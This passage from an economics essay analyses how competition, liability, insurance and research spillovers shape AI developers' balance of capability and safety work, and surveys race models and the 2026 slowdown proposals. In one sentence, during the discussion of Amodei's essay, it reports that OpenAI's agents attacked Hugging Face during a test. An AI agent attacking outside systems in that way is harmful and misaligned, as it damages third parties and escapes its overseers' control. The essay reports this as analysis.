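This leaves out everyone abroad and all future generations.

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). For a developer that would lose $1 trillion, θ is $1 trillion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about 0.0003. If κ is 0.02, meaning the developer keeps 2 cents of every dollar of benefit, κ/θ is about 68. The 0.02 is an assumption, though economists have tried to estimate such shares for other innovations.

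Suppose the move brings society a benefit of $20 million. Society breaks even if the move raises the probability of the disaster by about 6 in a billion. The developer breaks even at an increase of about 4 in 10 million, where its shares of the benefit and the expected loss are both $400,000. At that increase, society's expected loss is $1.36 billion.

The correcting charge is about $394,000 per researcher, close to the average salary in OpenAI's adverts for safety jobs. This is enough because the charge only has to cancel the developer's profit from moving a researcher, which is never more than $400,000. A charge equal to the damage at the developer's present stopping point, $1.36 billion, would be more than three thousand times as high and would also prevent moves that benefit society.

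The right charge would be very hard to set because it would leave the developer only about $6,000 to gain from each move, before counting its own share of the risk. If the government overestimated κB by 2 percent, or $8,000, the developer would make no moves. If it underestimated κB by 2 percent, the developer would accept more than twice as much risk as society would want.

The ratio of 68 also doesn't determine how many researchers are in the wrong job, which depends on how quickly the danger grows as people leave safety work. Suppose ΔR doubles with every 100 researchers who move. The developer would then move about 600 more people than would be best for society. Those moves would bring about $12 billion in benefits and raise the probability of the disaster by about 0.006 percentage points, an expected loss of more than $190 billion. If ΔR doubled with every 20 researchers, the developer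 would move only about 120 too many.

### Smaller disasters and ordinary product failures

The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. In all the cases below, κ stays at 0.02 and B at $20 million.

| Disaster | Loss to society | Loss to the developer | θ | κ/θ | Highest ΔR society would accept | Highest ΔR the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans die | $3.4 quadrillion | $1 trillion | 0.0003 | 68 | 6 in a billion | 4 in 10 million |
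| The same, with a smaller developer | $3.4 quadrillion | $50 billion | 0.000015 | 1,360 | 6 in a billion | 8 in a million |
| All 8 billion people die | $80 quadrillion | $1 trillion | 0.0000125 | 1,600 | 1 in 4 billion | 4 in 10 million |
| One million Americans die | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 in a million | 4 in 10 million |
| A model leaks customers' files | $50 million | $200 million | 4 | 0.005 | 40 in 100 | 2 in 1,000 |

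Changing B moves both limits by the same proportion, so it does not affect whether the developer does too much capability work. Raising κ, the developer's share of the benefit, increases the excess. If that share were 20 percent instead of 2 percent, κ/θ in the first case would rise from 68 to 680.

With these inputs, a developer that would lose $1 trillion does too much capability work only if the disaster would kill more than 5 million Americans. For smaller disasters, it would lose enough to be more careful than society would want. But this assumes that a disaster killing a million people would destroy the whole company. If the company lost only a tenth of its value, θ would be 0.01 and κ/θ would be 2, so it would do too much capability work. The result therefore depends largely on whether courts, customers and investors would hold the company responsible.

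In the last case, a coding assistant leaks files, which costs customers $50 million. The developer loses $200 million because many of them cancel their contracts. θ can be greater than 1 because a customer who leaves for a rival is a loss to the developer but not to society. The developer therefore has too strong an incentive to prevent leaks, and would keep more people working on prevention than society needs.

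*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts can sell it to more banks and hospitals, so it has a commercial reason to pay for the research. A method that makes a rare catastrophe slightly less likely attracts few customers. Even for ordinary products, the market works less well when customers can't see how safe a product is.

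Trout cites the survey by Grace and colleagues as evidence that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. About the same share of researchers wanted more priority for safety research whether or not the examples included biased AI decisions, but fewer chose "much more" when the examples included them. This is weak evidence, since a small change in wording can easily shift people between neighbouring answers. The better reason to expect neglect is that hardly any victims of a catastrophe could cancel a contract.

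The developer's own staff would also die in the worst disasters, but this adds very little to θ. If a developer valued the lives of 20,000 employees and family members at $10 million each, its loss would rise from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion, and κ/θ would fall from 68 to 57. Managers who care about everyone else could change the result completely, but then the company would no longer be maximising profit.

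### When damages exceed a company's assets

The law could raise θ by making developers pay for the harm they cause, but only up to what they can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and might cause a disaster that does $500 billion of damage, and a $200 million safety programme would lower the probability of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

The programme would prevent $500 million of expected damage, so for society, it is well worth the cost. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the programme would reduce its expected losses by only $50 million, which is less than the programme costs. Raising the damages to $1 trillion would not change this, because the developer could not pay even the original $500 billion.

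Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Limited assets can also make safety slightly cheaper for the company, because victims can't later take money it has already spent on safety. But if the probability of the disaster is 1 percent, this saves the company only about 1 cent per dollar spent on safety. Trout cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

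Trout then asks whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but several start-ups probably could not, including Anthropic, which was then valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so a $20 billion bill would probably no longer bankrupt it.

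Trout concludes from this that limited assets aren't the main problem at the largest developers. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and gives more weight to the race for customers and to research that benefits rivals. But at $10 million per life, $20 billion covers only 2,000 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, far more than any developer is worth. Limited assets therefore matter more for the disasters that most worry people who make the externality argument than for the accidents Trout considers.

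For damage that insurers can cover, compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk before a disaster happened. If an insurer covered $20 billion and put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. A developer that halved the chance could save $100 million a year. This requires insurers to be able to judge the risk, and Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, is more confident that they can than many critics of insurance as a form of regulation are.

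According to Trout, current insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed most of the population, and after extinction there would be no claimants or courts.

Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers premiums even for disasters that nobody could insure. The premiums would work as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. Unlike a flat charge per researcher, they would fall when a developer became safer. But officials would have to estimate each developer's risk, and nobody can measure differences in risk of a few in a billion. Bengio and colleagues report that most measures to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legally required.

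### Safety findings that rivals can use

Even a developer that paid for all the damage it caused would do too little safety research, because many safety findings also help its rivals. Suppose a new way to detect deception would cost $60 million to develop and would reduce the chance that each of four developers causes the $3.4 quadrillion disaster by 1 in 100 million. Society would gain $34 million per developer, or $136 million in total, so the method is worth developing. But a developer that funded it alone would spend $60 million to reduce its own expected damages by only $34 million.

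Without any charge or liability, the developer that found the method would gain only $40,000 from it. The disaster would cost that developer $1 trillion whichever company caused it, and the method lowers the total probability of the disaster by 4 in 100 million.

Now suppose the government charges every developer for the full expected damage from its own systems. The company that develops the method saves about $34 million in charges, and its three rivals save about $102 million between them. But developing the method costs $60 million, so each company would rather let another one pay. To get the method developed, the government would have to add a subsidy of at least $26 million, or the four companies would have to share the cost.

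Sharing the cost of research can work when there are few companies and they trust each other. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings, since all of them save money when cars become safer. Trout thinks a small group of AI developers could fund research the same way if they were insured through a company they owned together. Patents help less if rivals can copy an idea undetected.

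The problem is probably worst for basic research, which has high initial costs and uncertain results, and mainly produces knowledge that other companies can use. Improving a known method, such as training a model on human preferences, fits the developer's own products more closely, and the company that pays for it keeps more of the benefit.

Capability findings spill over too, which is one reason κ may be small, so spillovers alone don't show that a company will favour capability work over safety work. But a company can usually sell a more capable model before its rivals catch up, while it can't charge the general public for slightly reducing their risk of death.

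### Why a tax and a research subsidy may both be needed

Climate economists have studied a similar pair of problems. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models scientists who choose in each period whether to improve clean technology, such as renewable energy, or dirty technology, such as fossil fuels. They choose the work with the higher expected profit, which depends on their chance of success, the price of what the technology produces, the size of its market and how advanced it already is.

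The more advanced technology has the advantage when people can easily replace one kind of energy with the other. If the chances of success are equal and each discovery is a small step, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is about

(Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Ac and Ad measure how advanced the clean and dirty technologies are, α is the share of machines in production, and ε measures how easily one kind of energy replaces the other. Suppose α is one third and ε is 4, which makes the exponent 2. If clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, clean research brings a quarter of the profit that dirty research does. All the scientists then work on dirty technology, and the gap grows. In the model, pollution eventually destroys the environment.

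A subsidy that made clean research more than four times as profitable would lead the scientists to switch to it. If the two kinds of energy are close enough substitutes, the subsidy can be temporary, because scientists will stay with clean technology once it is far enough ahead. Waiting makes the switch harder because the subsidy then has to overcome a larger gap.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best policy also includes a tax on pollution. The tax reduces the damage people do now. The subsidy rewards scientists for knowledge that later scientists will build on, because that knowledge is worth more to society than the profit from a short-lived patent. With only the tax, a government would usually have to set it higher, and people would give up more consumption than necessary. The $60 million safety method is a similar case, because a charge for risk doesn't pay a company for the benefits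 to its rivals.

The comparison with clean energy is too favourable to safety research in one respect. Renewable energy can replace coal, but most safety work makes a capable AI system less dangerous without replacing it, like a filter on a chimney. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered research of this kind and found that the subsidy has to be permanent and slows long-run growth, because it takes researchers away from raising productivity. A new design that was both safer and more capable than existing models would be closer to renewable energy, so temporary support might be enough.

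They also mention technologies that reduce pollution or repair the environment for the whole world. Private researchers in their model do no work on these, because nobody can charge for the benefit. AI developers do some safety work, which is consistent with the model because part of it makes their products better.

There is good evidence that researchers respond to such incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. Aghion's *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* reports that car companies in 80 countries filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones when they faced higher fuel prices, though they also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a 2022 review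 by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, reports ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. But drivers see the price of fuel every time they fill the tank, and a charge based on a disputed estimate of a tiny risk might have a weaker effect.

A subsidy for research in general wouldn't solve the problem. Lockwood and colleagues found that the best income tax in their model would raise welfare by only 1.2 percent, while a subsidy aimed at research would raise it by more than 40 times as much. An income tax works poorly because people with the same salary can have very different effects on others. The size of the gain depends on their high estimate of the benefits of medical research. Two other methods they considered gave estimates about a third and a sixth as large.

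Their model treats research as a single profession. Within AI, a subsidy for all research would also pay for more capability work, and a higher tax on large salaries would fall on both safety and capability researchers, since job adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar base pay for many posts. A government would have to subsidise safety work specifically, but Lockwood and colleagues warn that people could game large subsidies for particular professions. For example, a developer could move its engineers to a "reliability and safety" department and leave their work unchanged.

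### How much a society should spend

None of this says how much safety work would be enough. Jones approached the question by asking what a person who cared only about their own life would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is in years of consumption. With $10 million per life and average consumption of $56,000 a year, it is about 180. Jones's rough calculation uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent:

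0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent

Jones puts the lower bound for this at about 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

In the full model in Jones's draft of March 2025, the elasticity depends on how much people have already spent. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

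| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Twenty years until the danger comes | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

These figures appear to be much too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only about 0.6 years of GDP, so people would pay far more than the result is worth to them. The draft seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

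If the cost covers all ten years, the right amount to spend is 15.8 percent when the risk is 10 percent, not when it is 1 percent, and 8.3 percent when the risk is 5 percent. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, people should spend nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Typical answers in the AI Impacts surveys were 5 or 10 percent, so the estimates of many AI researchers would still justify large spending. But the survey questions also covered severe disempowerment, and none was about a ten-year period.

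Jones gives a simple condition for spending nothing. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T the number of years until the danger comes, and W the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. People should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

At the baseline, the first dollar spent buys 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 dollars' worth of safety, so Jones recommends spending. It would buy only 60 cents' worth if spending were five times less effective, or 30 cents' worth if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Correcting the ten-year cost removes T, the factor of 10, from the formula, so the first dollar buys only 30 cents' worth even at the baseline.

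Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. The same problem with costs affects these results, so the average is probably too high and the share with zero spending too low.

The rough calculation is more plausible if the 1.8 percent is a total instead of a yearly amount. With an elasticity of 0.01, raising spending by 1 percent lowers a 1 percent risk by one in a million, which is worth $10 per person. People should therefore keep spending until a further 1 percent increase would cost $10 each, which happens at a total of $1,000 each. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years.

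Even Jones's corrected figure for the United States alone is far more than the whole world seems to spend on safety research. If each of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 headcount cost $1 million a year, including computing power, the total would be $1.1 billion, about a thirtieth of that figure. Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

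The elasticity is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys. If it is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the $34 billion falls to $3.4 billion a year, still about three times the field's assumed current cost. If it is 0.0001, the figure falls to $340 million, which is less than that assumed cost.

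## How competition between developers changes the incentive

Even a developer with no rivals would do too much capability work if it received a larger share of the benefits than it bore of the losses. Competition gives it another reason to hurry, because a better model also takes customers from other companies. In the example of a disaster that kills all Americans, a developer that stood to gain $400,000 by moving one more researcher into capability work would accept an added risk of up to 4 in 10 million. Suppose the move also won $2 million of profit from rivals. Society gains nothing from that $2 million, because the rivals lose it, but the developer would now accept an added risk of up to 24 in 10 million, six times as much.

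Competition can also make caution less effective. A developer that waits for safety research to catch up may simply let a rival build the dangerous system first. But a disaster could ruin both companies, so neither can ignore the danger completely. Two selfish companies may therefore both race or both hold back, depending on how large the danger is.

### Teams that can win by skimping on safety

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

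A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut only does harm if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the harm balance when

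s = µ / (en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each choosing a level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When no team knows how capable any team is, each chooses s = µ/(ne), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the hostility between them, and µ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to care how safe its project would be. Halving the hostility between two teams makes both choose complete safety.

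Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race between two teams in which capability and safety precautions matter equally to who wins, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. A team that knows it has a long lead can take precautions and still win, but a team with a close rival could lose by taking the same precautions. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the danger.

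The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people behave in a two-player race. Risky choices sped up a player's progress but also built up risk for that player, and falling behind led people to make them. Rivalry can apparently encourage people to take risks even when they bear those risks themselves.

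### Two companies that would both lose everything

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, rises at that speed. Safety, X, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 and protects both companies equally. X might stand for the state of alignment research or for how well institutions are prepared.

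Let D be the distance between the more capable company and safety. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, given that none has happened yet:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

There is no danger while capability stays at or below the level of safety. Once capability exceeds safety, the hazard jumps to λ₀ and may rise further with the gap D between them, through φ(D), though not at an increasing rate. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing model stays dangerous until safety catches up.

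Before a disaster, company i with rival j earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

When a company races, its profit grows at rate α, but a racing rival reduces that growth by β. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when both race. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, and neither company considers harm to anyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may run some distance ahead of safety before stopping to wait. Once the companies are level, they wait for safety to catch up if it is close enough, then advance at the same speed as safety, g.

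A strategy is an equilibrium if neither company could do better by abandoning it while the other keeps following it. Which strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing forever the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

The following example illustrates the result with invented numbers. Suppose racing makes a company's profit grow by 40 percent a year, a racing rival reduces that growth by 20 percentage points, and safety advances at half its full speed. Companies discount future profit at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The values below are in years of current profit.

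| Effective hazard | Example | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 10% a year | 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α, here 20% a year | 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is 5 percent a year, both companies race, because raising their growth from 10 to 20 percent a year more than makes up for the risk of losing everything. The chance of a disaster within ten years is then 39 percent. Two companies can therefore accept a very large risk even though a disaster would cause them to lose everything, and this calculation leaves out the losses to outsiders.

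With a 15 percent hazard, both companies would be better off slowing to the pace of safety progress, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. A leader that does so gives up 20 points of growth to avoid the hazard, while its rival keeps racing. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader facing a rival that always races would lose about 1.5 percent of its value by slowing until the rival caught up. If the rival would slow down too after catching up, waiting would be worthwhile.

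When the risk is 25 percent, a leading company gains more in safety by slowing down than it loses in growth, even if its rival never slows. High risk can therefore make self-interested companies hold back, but this argument depends on one company having a lead. If the companies are level and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the danger by stopping, because the racing company's model determines it.

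The range in which companies could pace but may end up racing has width (1 − g)β. If a rival's progress didn't reduce a company's profits, β would be zero and this range would disappear. The more easily developers can take each other's customers, the wider the range is and the more they could gain from an agreement.

Even companies that follow the pacing strategy won't wait indefinitely. In the example with a 15 percent hazard, two equally advanced companies would pause if safety could catch up within about a year, but would race if that took longer. At 25 percent, they would wait up to about two years. A long pause means giving up growth while the existing models remain dangerous, so a slowdown that starts late may be worth too little to the companies.

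### Faster safety research and hidden models

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies that pace can grow faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the limits fall from 10 and 20 percent to 4 and 8 percent. At a hazard of 5 percent, racing was the only equilibrium before, but now pacing and racing are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed.

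Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's models only after a delay of L, when the rival releases them. A company that breaks an agreement can race unobserved for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival can then race too, but can't take away the lead.

With a hazard of 11 percent in the example, an agreement would hold only if companies couldn't hide new models for more than about six months. At 15 percent, it would hold even if they could hide them for up to about three years. Below the 10 percent limit, it would fail however quickly hidden models were discovered, and above 20 percent, secrecy wouldn't prevent pacing.

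Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but in their earlier model, a team that sees a close rival can only cut its own safety before a single, final race. Companies that compete repeatedly can use the same information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

### If companies chose how much safety work to do

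Fudenberg and Koh's model fixes the speed of safety, g, so it explains how fast companies build AI but not how they divide researchers between capability and safety work. In the model, a company that paces can't hire more safety researchers to advance sooner, and one that races can't take people away from safety research.

If companies could choose g, pacing companies would have a clear reason to fund safety research. In the example, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise each pacing company's value from 5 to about 5.6 years of current profit. If one company paid for the improvement alone, its rival would still get half the benefit, as with the spillovers Trout describes.

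Racing companies would have much less reason to pay for safety work. If the hazard were constant, a higher g would not raise their value, because their capabilities would still stay ahead of safety and the danger would be the same. If the hazard rose with the gap between capabilities and safety, they would gain something from keeping that gap smaller. But moving researchers or chips to safety would slow their capability work and leave them behind a rival that moved none.

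*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed, which raises a company's chance of being first to build AGI, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts more of those resources towards speed. By this reasoning, 1,000 researchers spread over four developers would do more capability work in total than the same 1,000 spread over two.

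Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in a large enough market, companies race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Presumably each company expects a rival to build AGI anyway and expose it to the danger. Mergers and cautious public projects that enter the race can therefore make society better off in some versions of the model.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

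Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much rivalry matters. In the paper's model, three developers compete to advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates from data.

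The developers go faster than the common rule because each one ignores the danger it creates for the other two and wants to beat them to a commercial prize. Gan finds that the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Both figures are averages, because the share depends on which of the two causes is removed first.

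Gan's method partly guarantees that the contest will look important. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research. At that speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without a contest, each developer would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that it explains the difference. If developers hurry because they underestimate the danger, Gan would be wrongly attributing their speed to the contest.

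In this model, requiring every racing developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, and that the rest grows only with the square root of the computing power developers devote to safety. Shifting computing power to safety would help more if safety research used the extra power more productively.

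### Competition over ordinary product failures

Competition can have the opposite effect when a safety failure makes a company lose its own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies harms such as a chatbot's bad advice or offensive language, not catastrophes. In the paper, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking may lose its reputation or pay a fine.

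The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, which lowers a firm's costs and lets it win sales from the others.

Those sales are why competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. In Tsoy's formulas, a single firm's gain from lower accident costs is larger than the industry's gain per firm by a factor of

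(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling safety data halves the avoidable accidents, each firm uses about 53 percent more than would maximise the firms' joint profit.

Adding more competitors doesn't always make products safer, though. Each firm then sells less and has less to gain from reducing its costs, so the firms' own demand for safety falls. The comparison with industry profit also leaves out harm to customers that costs the firms nothing, so 53 percent more may still be too little for society.

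The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it captures half of the gain in each negotiation, charges a flat subscription, and supplies data whose value to customers grows with the square root of its amount, it would supply only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit, as long as the firms still do some safety training themselves. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum safety standard for the provider's model can raise both safety and profits, but a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

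Frontier developers resemble the provider much more than the travel agencies, so the more encouraging result applies mainly to their customers. Because Tsoy's main model has only one provider, it can't show whether rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them safer. But the mechanism probably works for developers too, at least for failures that drive customers away.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

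In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei thought a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

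The proposal had three parts. Each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

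Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support for a slowdown. President Trump rejected one. The companies' position resembles the middle row of the table, where each would prefer to slow down if the others did too. Amodei wrote that coordination would provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, a slower pace would also free resources for alignment, interpretability and testing. An agreement could therefore move some researchers into safety work.

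David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, replied that the companies should slow down. His argument, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), was that OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead of everyone else that they needed nobody's permission. He said they also had good commercial reasons to slow down, because they could face huge lawsuits after a damaging cyberattack and customers already avoided unpredictable models.

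Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports Sacks, since two companies can restrain each other without a government if the danger to their own profits is high enough. If that danger is low, they will race even when the expected loss to everyone else is enormous. If it is intermediate, each company needs to know that the other is slowing down, and it can't rule out secret training on the basis of a public promise. The threat of lawsuits also becomes a weaker deterrent once the damage exceeds what a company could pay.

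Critics also suspected that the proposal would protect the companies that made it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. For example, a $20 million audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $40 million. The article compares the plan to American airline regulation, under which officials approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar argument and adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

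A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would still burden challengers just as they became strong enough to compete with the leaders. It could therefore protect incumbents, but that doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe is small. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces risk largely because it stops developers from gaining an advantage over each other by going faster, which is the same feature that critics dislike.

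AI companies' support for a slowdown does not prove that the danger is large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced companies gain from a joint slowdown only when the hazard is high, but the model assumes that development costs nothing. Real developers spend billions on it, so an agreement to spend less could raise their profits even if AI were perfectly safe. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings, but a slowdown can reduce competition even if its supporters are sincere.

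In Gan's model, speed would also stop being an advantage if every developer published its capability findings at once. None could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This would help open-source developers instead of shutting them out. But Gan warns that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. If rivals don't trust an evaluator's reports, the reports can't reassure them that Anthropic is slowing down. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have also given evaluators only part of the access an employee could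 have, partly to protect trade secrets.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development, especially when AI systems improve themselves. Townhall had complained that the first essay ignored product liability. The second essay's proposal, as thezvi quotes it, would keep existing liability in place and hold companies responsible for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules.

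Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The delay shows that a developer will sometimes slow down without a binding agreement. But six weeks is short compared with the 51 months that separate racing from the common rule in Gan's model. When one developer slows down in that model, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that covers everyone. Gan also expects little effect from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

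Competition for staff might push developers to be safer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's experience, and he has an obvious interest in the story, but the effect is plausible because a company that ignores what researchers want may have to pay more to hire them. thezvi objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages its rivals to build more capable models as well as copy its safety practices.

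## The case that the allocation is sound or correcting itself

A developer that keeps 2 cents of every dollar its capability work is worth has no commercial reason to consider the other 98 cents. A defender of the current allocation can therefore argue that the world has too little capability research, even though developers are racing to do more.

### Benefits that developers don't keep

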